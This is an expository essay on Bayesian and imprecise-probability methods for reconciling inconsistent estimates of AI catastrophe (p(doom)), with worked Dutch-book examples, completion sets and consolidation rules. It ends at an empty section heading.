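# Reporting a set of coherent probabilities when estimates of AI catastrophe conflict

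## When probabilities about AI risk do not fit together

People often put a number on the danger from artificial intelligence (AI), whether or not they worry about it. This number, nicknamed p(doom), is a person's credence in an AI catastrophe. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what makes a collection of credences reasonable and how credences should change with evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* surveys the field.

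Someone who gives a p(doom) usually also has a view on how soon powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it would be once it did. These probabilities constrain one another, so three estimates that are each sensible on their own can together violate the laws of probability. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that at least one of them must change, but it may not determine which.

### Coherence and conditional probability

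Coherent probabilities follow three laws. No probability is below 0. A claim that must be true has probability 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Forecasts about AI also lean heavily on conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the supposition of another. Write P(D given A) for the probability of D supposing that A is true. The standard formula defines it as a ratio:

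P(D given A) = P(D and A) / P(A), provided P(A) is above 0.

Multiply both sides by P(A) and the formula becomes a recipe for joint events: P(D and A) = P(A) × P(D given A).

A list of credences is coherent if at least one assignment of probabilities obeys all these rules and agrees with every item on the list. This requirement is easy to meet. A person who thinks catastrophe almost certain can have coherent credences, and so can a person who thinks the whole worry absurd, because coherence depends only on whether the credences are consistent with each other, not on how accurate they are.

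### Three judgments that cannot all stand

Take a forecaster who considers two events. A is the arrival of powerful AI by some fixed date. D is an AI catastrophe by the same date, of a kind that requires powerful AI, so that D cannot happen without A. She makes three judgments:

- P(A) = 0.5
- P(D given A) = 0.2
- P(D) = 0.15

The forecaster is fictional, and the arithmetic illustrates the general theory rather than any published forecast. Because D requires A, "D and A" is the same event as D. Her first two judgments therefore imply that D has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, but she gives it 0.15.

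The traditional argument that even five percentage points matter is that a person with such credences would accept a set of bets that must lose money. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book, and the argument goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. It assumes that a person's credence sets the price she considers fair, so someone with credence 0.15 in D would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if D happens for $0.15. The simplest example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two tickets. A person has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, so she pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so she has spent $105 to get $100.

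The AI forecaster's mistake is harder to see because one of her judgments is conditional, so exposing the mistake takes a conditional bet. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes de Finetti's version, which pays $1 if both A and D happen and nothing if A happens without D. If A does not happen, the bet is called off and the buyer gets the price back. The price a person considers fair for this bet is their P(D given A).

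Now let her make three trades, all at her own prices. She buys a bet on D for 0.15. She sells a bet on D conditional on A for 0.20. And she sells one fifth of a bet on A: a full bet on A costs 0.50, so she takes in 0.10 and owes 0.20 if A happens. Her gains and losses, in dollars, are these:

| Outcome | Bought: D at 0.15 | Sold: D conditional on A at 0.20 | Sold: 0.2 of a bet on A at 0.50 | Total |
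|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | +0.85 | −0.80 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| A without D | −0.15 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| No A, hence no D | −0.15 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.05 |

There is no fourth outcome. She loses five cents whatever the future holds.

She loses five cents whatever happens because the two bets she sells add up, in every outcome, to selling a single bet on D at 0.10, and she buys that same bet at 0.15. In general, the loss equals P(D) minus P(A) × P(D given A). If that difference were negative, a bookmaker would reverse all three trades. The loss also grows with the stakes, so with $100 bets she would lose $5. For that reason, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, divide the sure loss by the size of the bets to measure how incoherent someone is.

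The example rests on two theorems. The Dutch Book theorem is that if someone's prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets guarantees them a loss. The converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, is that no set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey those laws. Hájek stresses that the argument needs both theorems, because if coherent people were equally exposed to sure losses, avoiding such losses would be no reason to become coherent.

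How much this proves is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the loss is sure only if someone places and settles the bets, and the forecaster can decline. She might even meet a confused bookmaker who makes the opposite trades and gives her a sure gain of five cents. The price she would pay for a bet can also differ from her credence when winning has side effects. AI catastrophe is an extreme case, since a ticket that pays out after human extinction is worth nothing to its holder, however likely she thinks extinction is. The price of a conditional bet may not match the conditional probability it is meant to measure, either. Hájek adapts an example in which you think it unlikely that you would ever know the CIA was spying on you, given that it was. You would still pay a high price for the corresponding conditional bet, because by the time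 anyone could settle it, you would know.

So the argument shouldn't rest much on money. Ramsey's own point was that a person who breaks the laws of probability values the same option differently depending on how it is described, and I think this survives the objections fairly clearly in the AI case. The forecaster values a bet on D at 0.15 when asked directly and at 0.10 when asked in two steps. Even this reading assumes that her credences guide how she values options and that several small bets are together worth the sum of their separate values. Readers who dislike these assumptions can turn to James Joyce's 1998 argument, which involves no bets. He argued that for any incoherent credences, some alternative assignment is closer to the truth however things turn out.

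### Where the fault lies

Once the forecaster has found the conflict, the obvious way to fix it is to look for the wrong number. She can keep any two of her judgments and solve for the third.

| She changes only | From | To | The three judgments then read |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(D) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| P(D given A) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| P(A) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 |

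Any one of these changes would make her probabilities coherent, but each implies a different error. The first implies that she overstated the chance of catastrophe by half, the second that she underestimated how dangerous powerful AI is, and the third that she underestimated how likely it is to arrive. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one of them. She could also adjust two or all three numbers slightly.

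De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, call a group of judgments like hers a minimal inconsistent set, because the three are inconsistent together but removing any one makes the rest consistent. The bets also show this. Without the trade on A, the first two trades gain her five cents whenever A happens, so she no longer faces a sure loss.

Some conflicts can be resolved by changing certain estimates but not others. Suppose a second forecaster also says P(A) = 0.5, but puts P(D given A) at 0.1 and P(D) at 0.2. If she keeps the last two and solves for P(A), she gets 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, which is not a possible probability. P(A) therefore cannot be her only mistake. Because D requires A, P(D) equals P(D given A) multiplied by P(A), so it can never exceed P(D given A). Her estimates of these two already conflict, and a bookmaker can exploit that without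 using her estimate of P(A). If the forecaster buys a bet on D at 0.2 and sells one on D conditional on A at 0.1, she loses 0.10 if A happens, with or without a catastrophe, and 0.20 if A doesn't happen.

De Bona and Finger would call her P(A) "free", meaning that it belongs to no minimal inconsistent set. She still cannot ignore it while she adjusts the other two. If she lowers P(D) from 0.2 to 0.1, just enough to reconcile it with P(D given A) = 0.1, the pair is coherent only if A is certain, and she gave A a probability of 0.5. To keep that 0.5 and change only one number, she has to cut P(D) to 0.05 or raise P(D given A) to 0.4. De Bona and Finger use a case with the same structure to show that a good measure of inconsistency cannot disregard free judgments. The fact that P(A) is free also does not show that 0.5 is correct, and it may be wrong along with one of the others.

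### Is the conflict real?

All of this assumes that the three numbers measure the same things. That is a large assumption for p(doom), and I suspect that many apparent contradictions between published figures would disappear if we restated carefully what each figure measures.

The first step is to define the event. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* cites Isaac King's observation that some people count dystopian futures as doom while others mean only human extinction, and that some include the deliberate misuse of AI while others mean only AI that pursues the wrong goals. More careful terms don't fully remove the ambiguity, since even "existential catastrophe" has no uniform definition, as Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. If the forecaster's 0.2 was about extinction and her 0.15 was about extinction or a permanent loss of human control, her estimates don't conflict.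 Extinction gets 0.10, and the remaining 0.05 goes to futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. If instead the 0.15 was for extinction alone and the 0.2 covered both outcomes, the mismatch in definitions makes the conflict worse.

The same goes for whether D requires A. A commenter on the LessWrong post *stop talking about p doom* asked whether catastrophes from sources other than AI should count toward p(doom). If the forecaster's 0.15 includes, for example, an engineered pandemic unrelated to AI, that could account for the extra 0.05. The betting table would then have a fourth row, D without A, in which she wins 0.95, so she would no longer face a sure loss.

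Estimates can also seem to conflict because they cover different periods. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, which collects figures from well-known people, warns that the time horizon is often missing. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 and 0.2 for events by 2040, which multiply to 0.1, and 0.15 for a catastrophe by 2100. Her estimates are coherent because the remaining 0.05 can fall in the sixty years after 2040.

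Estimates can also seem to conflict because people leave out the conditions attached to them. *quick polls on agi doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses P(doom) to mean the probability of doom given AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Someone who answers 0.2 there and tells a friend 0.10 the next day is being consistent if she gives AGI a probability of 0.5 and both figures concern the same catastrophe and date. Less obvious conditions can cause the same confusion. If her 0.2 assumed that governments would regulate AGI, it is not her P(D given A), which also has to cover futures where they do not.

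Rounding could also explain much of the gap, but not all of it. If the forecaster rounds to the nearest 0.05, the unrounded values behind her 0.5 and 0.2 are at most 0.525 and 0.225, whose product is about 0.118. The unrounded value behind her 0.15 is at least 0.125.

She should write out each judgment with its event, date and condition, then estimate all three probabilities again on the same day, since estimates from different months may conflict only because she learned something in between. She should also confirm that D, as now written, cannot happen without A. If she still stands by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15 after that, the three estimates do conflict.

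A real conflict is sometimes easy to resolve. If one judgment comes from a less reliable source, rests on weaker evidence than the others, or is a plain slip, the forecaster should change that one. Often she will find no such reason. De Bona and Finger mention experts who lack the resources to check their own consistency, but learning that she is such an expert would not show her which number is wrong. The proposal examined here is for cases in which no reason favours one judgment over the others. Under this proposal, she should stop looking for the mistaken number and keep every coherent set of probabilities compatible with her judgments. She should then report the full range of probabilities that those sets give for an AI catastrophe, from lowest to highest.

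## The set of probability functions that fit a list of judgments

If the forecaster had made only one of her three judgments, she would have no conflict to resolve, but most of the question would still be open. Mathematicians and philosophers developed the idea of keeping every coherent set of probabilities for situations like this, where it is also easiest to define.

### From judgments to completions

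The first step is to list the possible states of the world, in only as much detail as the question needs. Because D requires A, the running example has three: A and D both happen, A happens without D, or A does not happen. These states have probabilities x, y and z. A probability function for these events is any choice of x, y and z that add up to 1, with none below 0. Every other probability follows from these three. P(A) is x + y, P(D) is x, and P(D given A) is x / (x + y).

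Each judgment then becomes an equation:

- P(A) = 0.5 becomes x + y = 0.5.
- P(D) = 0.15 becomes x = 0.15.
- P(D given A) = 0.2 becomes x = 0.2 × (x + y).

These equations are linear, meaning that they only add up multiples of the unknowns. Multiplying out the ratio makes the conditional judgment linear. Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, trace this step to Theodore Hailperin and warn that it is safe only if the condition has a probability above 0. If P(A) is 0, then x and y are both 0 and the equation becomes 0 = 0, however dangerous she thinks powerful AI would be. Her judgment that P(A) is 0.5 rules out this case.

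A completion is a probability function over all the events in question that fits a list of judgments. When the judgments are coherent, a function fits them if it satisfies every equation exactly.

If the forecaster has said only that P(A) = 0.5, then z is 0.5, and x and y can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 0.5. There are infinitely many completions, with x ranging from 0, where powerful AI never brings catastrophe, to 0.5, where it always does. One of them has x = 0.1, which agrees with her usual view of P(D given A). P(D) can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.5, and P(D given A) can be anything from 0 to 1 because she has said nothing about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

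The lower probability of an event is the lowest probability that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. Here D has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.5. A function that makes D as likely as possible makes its absence as unlikely as possible, so the upper probability of D is 1 minus the lower probability of no catastrophe, which is also 0.5.

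A list of ranges contains less information than the set. "D" and "A without D" both have the range 0 to 0.5, but their probabilities add up to 0.5 in every completion, so if one is 0.4, the other is 0.1. Someone who saw only the two ranges might think both could be 0.4. Different sets can also have identical ranges. A set containing only the completions with x = 0 and x = 0.5 has the same lower and upper probabilities as the full set.

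### How to find the bounds

Finding the highest possible P(D) means making x as large as the equations allow. The standard method is linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. It works because the completions form a shape with flat sides, and a linear quantity always reaches its extremes at a corner. When P(A) = 0.5 is the only judgment, the shape is a line segment whose ends are the completions with x = 0 and x = 0.5, so it is enough to check those two. Longer lists of judgments produce shapes with more corners in more dimensions, and a computer searches them in the same way.

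A long list of exact judgments can still leave a wide range of possible values for another probability. Walley and colleagues imagine a tournament in which three football teams each play the other two, and a fan gives exact, coherent probabilities to the 27 possible combinations of results. If teams finish level on points, goals scored or a random draw decides the winner, but the fan has given no probabilities for these tie-breaks. The combinations that guarantee victory for team X have a total probability of 0.325, and all those in which X could win total 0.53. The probability that X wins the tournament can therefore be anywhere from 0.325 to 0.53.

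The same bounds can also be derived from bets. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* illustrates this with a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn of green, red and black balls in unknown proportions. The contestant would pay up to €4,000 for a prize worth nothing if the ball is green, €5,000 if it is red and €9,000 if it is black. How much should he pay for a different prize, worth €2,000 if the ball is green, €3,000 if it is red and €4,000 if it is black?

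One fifth of the original prize, bought at one fifth of its price, costs €800. With this trade he loses €800 on green, gains €200 on red and gains €1,000 on black. If he buys the new prize for €2,800, he loses €800 on green, gains €200 on red and gains €1,200 on black. The second trade is at least as good for every colour, so anyone who accepts the first should accept it too. No higher price follows from what he has said, because an urn with 20% green balls and 80% red ones is consistent with his judgment. With that urn, the original prize is worth exactly €4,000 on average and the new prize exactly €2,800.

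That price of €2,800 is an example of natural extension, which gives the tightest bounds that coherent judgments imply for a further quantity. Searching through the possible urns gives the same answer as searching through combinations of bets, because the two searches are dual forms of one linear programming problem. The forecaster can also reason with bets. A ticket on A pays out whenever a ticket on D does, so if she values the ticket on A at 0.50, she cannot coherently value the ticket on D above 0.50.

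Natural extension also tightens unnecessarily loose bounds. Suppose she says that P(A) is 0.5 and P(D) is at most 0.6. These judgments are consistent, but no probability function that fits both puts P(D) above 0.5. Natural extension therefore lowers the limit on P(D) to 0.5 and leaves her judgment about A unchanged.

### Two probabilities and their conjunction

Many arguments about AI risk depend on several claims all being true. Suppose a forecaster gives one event probability a and another probability b, and says nothing about how they are related. The two events define four states. If t is the probability that both events happen, then a, b and t determine the probabilities of the other three states.

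| State | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both happen | t |
| Only the first happens | a − t |
| Only the second happens | b − t |
| Neither happens | 1 − a − b + t |

None of these can be below 0. The middle two rows mean that t is at most a and at most b. The last row means that t is at least a + b − 1, and the top row that t is at least 0. Together they give the bounds:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b).

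Suppose she gives probability 0.6 to powerful AI by 2040 and 0.7 to nobody having a reliable way to control such systems by then. The probability that both are true lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying the two figures would give 0.42, but that assumes the events are independent. The joint probability falls towards 0.3 if companies delay building powerful AI until they can control it, and rises towards 0.6 if the methods that make AI powerful also make it harder to control.

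The range is this wide only because she has not said how the two events depend on each other. If she also states the probability that control is missing given that powerful AI has arrived, she can multiply it by 0.6 to get a single number instead of a range.

### What the set is supposed to represent

George Boole posed the problem behind these calculations in 1854, when he asked what a list of probabilities implies about a further event. He saw that the answer is usually a pair of bounds. De Finetti solved the problem for lists without conditional probabilities and called the result the fundamental theorem of probability. By this theorem, if someone has coherent probabilities for some events, the values she could coherently give to one further event form a nonempty interval. Mundici (2021) proves it in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* with little more than high-school mathematics.

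De Finetti did not think the interval described a new kind of belief. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, report that he and the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated this with a triangle. If you know only a triangle's longest and shortest sides, you can work out its smallest and largest possible areas, but it still has one exact area that you lack the information to calculate. On this reading, the forecaster with a range from 0 to 0.5 for catastrophe has only a partial description of her own opinion or has not finished forming it, and de Finetti would tell her to think harder.

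De Finetti also doubted that calculating with ranges was much use. In an example from 1931, the probability that a doctor will visit a patient is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability that the doctor can cure the patient, given a visit, is between 0.25 and 0.40. The probability of a visit and a cure is then between 0.20 and 0.38. He thought this range added little to saying that a cure is somewhat more doubtful than if the doctor were sure to come. Vicig and Seidenfeld concede that such inferences can be very imprecise, but point out that some methods lose much less precision than others.

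The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a person can think hard, know her own mind and still have no single probability. *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) is a classic statement of his view. Levi represented a person's state of belief by the set of probability functions that she regards as permissible for weighing up her options. He contrasted this with a "black box" view, on which one function is correct but she can't see which. He thought that declining to name a number can come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not justify one (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). A forecaster who has studied AI for years could therefore report a range from 0 to 0.5 as her finished judgment.

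Bas van Fraassen called such a set a person's "representor", and Richard Jeffrey defended a version of the same idea in 1983. According to Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities*, whatever is true of every function in the set is true of the person's state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members together represent one person's beliefs. If P(A) = 0.5 is all the forecaster has said, every member of her committee gives catastrophe a probability of at most 0.5. The members disagree about whether catastrophe is more likely than three heads in a row from a fair coin, so she has no view on that question.

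Peter Walley's theory, set out in a 1991 book, starts from the prices at which a person would buy or sell a bet. De Finetti had assumed that the two prices were the same. C. A. B. Smith dropped that assumption in 1961, and Peter Williams did so independently in the 1970s. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* gives the example of someone who would pay at most €0.30 for a ticket worth €1 if a claim is true, and would sell one for no less than €0.70. At prices in between, they need not trade. Walley called the highest buying price a lower prevision. For a ticket that pays 1 or nothing, it is the lower probability of the event.

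For Walley, the numbers describe what a person is willing to do, and the set of functions is another way to write those numbers. A person's buying prices are coherent exactly when some set of probability functions has those prices as its lowest values. This result is called the envelope theorem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* states it for both prices and probabilities. The forecaster who has committed only to P(A) = 0.5 would pay nothing for a ticket on D and would sell one only for 0.50 or more.

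All of these authors would calculate the same range from 0 to 0.5, but what a person may choose can depend on whether the range describes an unfinished opinion or a finished one. Daniel Ellsberg's urn is the standard illustration. A third of its chips are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they want more money, no single probability for black can justify both choices, because the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3.

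On de Finetti's reading, the pair of choices is therefore a mistake, because a person who settles on any single probability for black must give up one of them. On Levi's reading, the probability of black is indeterminate between 0 and 2/3, and expected winnings alone don't rule out either choice. A person who compares the lowest expected winnings of each bet will choose red over black (1/3 of the prize against 0) and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3). These choices support Levi's reading only if they come from indeterminate beliefs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that people may instead suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage.

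### What the range does not measure

The range from 0 to 0.5 contains every value of P(D) that is coherent with the forecaster's judgment about A. It resembles a confidence interval, but statisticians calculate confidence intervals from a sample. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The forecaster's range comes from her judgment, and no percentage belongs with it. Given that judgment, a coherent P(D) above 0.5 is impossible, not merely unlikely. She can narrow the range only by making further judgments, although new data may lead her to make them.

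The forecaster's range also differs from the spread between experts. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a group of worried forecasters put it at 0.25. Those numbers describe a disagreement between people, each of whom may have a precise opinion. The forecaster's range describes her own opinion and would be just as wide if everyone agreed with her. The comparison with a committee can mislead here, because the committee's members only represent what one person has left open.

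The set of completions assigns no weights to the possible values of P(D). If someone has said only that P(A) is 0.5, her judgment doesn't make a P(D) near 0.1 more or less credible than one near 0.4. She could instead treat P(D) as an unknown quantity and spread probability over its possible values. If she thinks every value from 0 to 0.5 is equally likely, the average is 0.25, and she is back to a single p(doom). But any such average needs weights that her judgment about P(A) doesn't provide. Lohn similarly objects that probability distributions, though familiar, impose a structure, such as a uniform or bell-shaped curve, that analysts can rarely justify.

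### Lohn's half-seen die

The measures that Lohn recommends come closest to lower and upper probabilities. In a May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, he argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability does not distinguish the two.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a probability of just 1/6 for rolling a star, rather than the 1/3 you would get by counting only the sides you have seen. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief. You also know that two sides are blank, which leaves four that could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility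 is 1 minus the evidence against it. Lohn writes the whole assessment as a triplet of evidence for, evidence against and ignorance, which for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

For this die, his two measures are the same as lower and upper probability. The hidden sides could have anywhere from zero to three stars, so if each side is equally likely to land face up, the probability of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Likewise, in the football tournament, the results that guarantee victory for team X give the lower probability, and those that allow it give the upper one. Miranda explains that the measures generally match lower and upper probability while the evidence stays fixed, because Belief, in the technical sense, is a special case of Walley's lower probability.

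The two approaches differ when an analyst combines several sources. Lohn considers two experts who give catastrophe probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20, and treats the rest of each expert's probability as evidence that no catastrophe will happen. Dempster's rule multiplies the experts' figures, discards the combinations in which they contradict each other and rescales what is left. Agreement on catastrophe gets 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and agreement on no catastrophe gets 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the combined Belief is 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.042. Plausibility is also about 0.042, because neither expert expressed any ignorance.

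The result is far below both experts' estimates. Lohn defends it by arguing that each expert has supplied independent evidence against catastrophe. If they had read the same articles, he would use a different method, whose result falls between their estimates. A third method, Yager's rule, treats the contradictions as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on probability, and he calls the variety of results an important shortcoming.

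He also uses the triplets to reinterpret the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried forecasters. He converts a triplet into a probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against. The sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which gives 0.001, and the worried group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives 0.25. The two groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they see against it and how much they do not know. He offers this only as a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the forecasters for triplets.

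But the conversion is hard to accept as a general rule. In the worried group's triplet, a total of 0.002 in evidence determines the estimate of 0.25, while lower and upper probabilities would run from 0.0005 to 0.9985 and would not single out 0.25. The problem is even clearer for the forecaster who has said only that P(A) = 0.5. Treated as a triplet, her position is [0, 0.5, 0.5], which Lohn's formula turns into a p(doom) of exactly 0, although she has never said that powerful AI would be safe.

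Lohn's request to policymakers does not depend on that formula. He wants them to keep asking experts how probable a catastrophe is, and to add two questions. The first is how certain the expert is that a catastrophe will happen, or how strong the evidence is that it will. The second is how certain the expert is that it will not happen, or how strong the evidence is against it. Lohn thinks the answers would show where experts really disagree, but he accepts that they could be less accurate than ordinary probability estimates, which analysts have had more practice making.

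The questions would help with a forecaster who has said too little, because they separate "I have reason to think this is unlikely" from "I don't know". They would help less with a forecaster who contradicts herself, because they cover one risk at a time. She can answer them carefully for D without noticing that her view of D is inconsistent with her views of A and of D given A.

### When no function fits

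If we restore all three of the forecaster's judgments, two of the equations together require x to be 0.10 and the third requires it to be 0.15. Her set of completions is therefore empty, so it has no lowest or highest value for P(D).

Using bets instead does not avoid this problem. With $100 bets, the forecaster's three trades lose her $5 in every outcome. Natural extension assumes that anyone who accepts a trade should also accept any trade that leaves her better off in every outcome. Because her judgments commit her to losing $5, they would also commit her to paying $4 for a ticket that pays $1 if D happens, since she would lose at most $4. With larger stakes, they would commit her to paying any price for the ticket. This is why, as Miranda notes, the formula for natural extension returns infinity for every bet when the starting judgments allow a sure loss. He advises checking for a sure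 loss before calculating anything else.

The agreement rule fails in the same way when no probability function fits her judgments. It attributes to her whatever is true of every function in the set, and any claim is trivially true of every function in an empty set. She would therefore count as having a credence of 0.01 in catastrophe and also a credence of 0.99.

In this report, the conflict is among judgments a forecaster has already made. Writers on imprecise probability often mention conflict too, but they usually mean conflicting evidence. For example, a forecaster might read one persuasive argument that AI will be dangerous and another that it will be safe, and respond with a wide but coherent range of probabilities.

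The table shows what happens to her range as she adds judgments.

| Judgments | Completions | Range for P(D) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every probability function on the three states | 0 to 1 |
| P(A) = 0.5 | x from 0 to 0.5, y = 0.5 − x, z = 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| P(A) = 0.5 and P(D given A) = 0.2 | x = 0.10, y = 0.40, z = 0.50 | 0.10 only |
| All three | None | Undefined |

Each judgment removes completions. De Finetti's theorem and natural extension are meant for the upper rows, where a person has said too little to fix P(D) and the width of the range shows how much she has left open. In the bottom row, her judgments contradict each other, so no probability function fits them all. Her range had already shrunk to a single value, and the contradiction left it empty rather than wider. To report a range, she needs a looser sense of "compatible" that allows a function to miss at least one of her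 judgments.

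## What counts as compatible when no function fits every judgment

Every probability function now contradicts at least one of the forecaster's judgments. Potyka and Thimm, in *Consolidation of Probabilistic Knowledge Bases by Inconsistency Minimization* (2014), list three ways to make contradictory judgments consistent: remove some of them, rewrite the claims they are about, or change their numbers. The forecaster already tried rewriting when she checked that her three estimates concerned the same events and the same date. She can still remove judgments or loosen their numbers.

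Discarding a judgment and loosening the judgments can lead to very different answers. De Bona, Finger and colleagues (2016), in *Consolidating Probabilistic Knowledge Bases via Belief Contraction*, imagine a traveller deciding whether to take an umbrella to "Rain City". A website puts the chance of rain at 60% or more, and a friend puts it at 30% or less. If the traveller discards one source, the chance is either between 60% and 100% or between 0% and 30%. If she loosens the two bounds just until they meet, it is somewhere from 30% to 60%. The only values that both approaches allow are 30% and 60%.

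### Keeping as many judgments as possible

Suppose the forecaster either keeps each judgment unchanged or drops it. She finds every coherent group of judgments that would become incoherent if she added any other judgment, then collects the completions of all these groups.

In the running example, any two of the three judgments are coherent together, but all three are not. This gives three groups of two, each with exactly one completion.

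| Judgments kept | No A | A without D | D | Judgment given up becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) = 0.5 and P(D given A) = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | P(D) = 0.10 |
| P(A) = 0.5 and P(D) = 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | P(D given A) = 0.30 |
| P(D given A) = 0.2 and P(D) = 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | P(A) = 0.75 |

She found these repairs earlier by solving for one number at a time, but now she keeps all of them. Across them, P(D) is 0.10 or 0.15, P(A) is 0.5 or 0.75, and P(D given A) is 0.2 or 0.3.

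The idea comes from a theory of belief change that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson introduced in 1985. In the theory's basic form, a person who gives up a belief must end up with a subset of her original beliefs. De Bona and colleagues think this is too coarse for probabilities. If a forecaster's estimate of 0.15 is slightly too high, she has to delete it, even though lowering it a little would preserve most of the information.

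Keeping every such group also lets a careless slip affect the result as much as a considered judgment. Suppose she had written P(D) = 0.9 by mistake. That contradicts each of her other judgments, so it forms a group of its own, and P(D) is now 0.10 or 0.90. She could avoid this by keeping only the groups with the most judgments, since her other two judgments form a larger group. In the original example this stricter rule changes nothing, because every group has two members. But the rule can also favor a view that a forecaster restates in several ways over one she stated once.

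### Whether mixtures belong in the set

P(D) is 0.15 in two of the three completions and 0.10 in the third, so values in between, such as 0.12, are missing. Mixtures would fill such gaps, because averaging two coherent functions state by state gives another coherent function. For example, an equal mixture of the first two rows has P(A) = 0.5, P(D) = 0.125 and P(D given A) = 0.25.

If her aim is to keep whole judgments, this mixture doesn't qualify, because it keeps only P(A) when she could have kept two. An equal mixture of all three functions keeps none of her judgments, with P(A) at about 0.583, P(D given A) at about 0.229 and P(D) at about 0.133.

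If she would rather loosen judgments than delete them, she can look for a minimal set of changes, as De Bona and colleagues do. A set of changes is minimal if moving any number back towards its original value, while leaving the others alone, would bring back the contradiction. There are usually infinitely many such sets, and they form a Pareto frontier, where no number can move closer to its original value unless another moves further away.

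In the running example, a function is on this frontier if P(A) is at least 0.5, P(D given A) is at least 0.2 and P(D) is at most 0.15. Moving P(A) or P(D given A) down towards its stated value would lower their product, P(D), and so move P(D) further from its own stated value. The functions that meet the three conditions form a triangle whose corners are the three completions in the table, so they are exactly the mixtures of those completions.

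The match doesn't hold for every list. The forecaster from earlier who says P(A) = 0.5, P(D given A) = 0.1 and P(D) = 0.2 has only two coherent pairs. Both include P(A) = 0.5, so every mixture of their completions does too. Loosening also allows a function that raises P(A) to 1 and sets P(D given A) and P(D) both to 0.1. This function matches her estimate of P(D given A) exactly and misses her estimate of P(D) by 0.10, compared with 0.15 if she also keeps P(A) at 0.5. Loosening can therefore change a judgment that belongs to no minimal conflict, while discarding leaves it unchanged.

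Work on combining sources offers another argument for mixtures. *A Generalization of the Conjunction Rule for Aggregating Contradictory Sources of Information* (Bronevich, 2015) describes a different rule for each assumption about reliability. If every source is reliable, the result is the set of functions that all of them allow. If at least one is reliable, the result is the smallest set that contains every function any of them allows. If each source has a known degree of reliability, the result is a weighted average.

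The forecaster could treat her three completions as sources and assume that at least one is right. Bronevich's rule then gives her the whole triangle, but only because he requires every set to contain the mixtures of its members. The assumption alone supports only the three completions. They put P(D) at 0.10 or 0.15, so if one of them is right, 0.12 is wrong.

Bronevich would also want her to report how much the sources contradict each other. To measure this for two probability functions, he adds up the smaller of the two probabilities in each state and subtracts the total from 1. The function she gets by lowering P(D) and the one she gets by raising P(D given A) contradict each other by only 0.05, but each contradicts the function with P(A) = 0.75 by 0.25. The ranges alone don't show that the first two repairs are much closer to each other than to the third.

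Including mixtures does not change the end points of the ranges. The lowest value of P(D) is 0.10 and the highest is 0.15 either way. Mixtures affect only whether the forecaster regards the values in between as possible.

### Minimising the total violation

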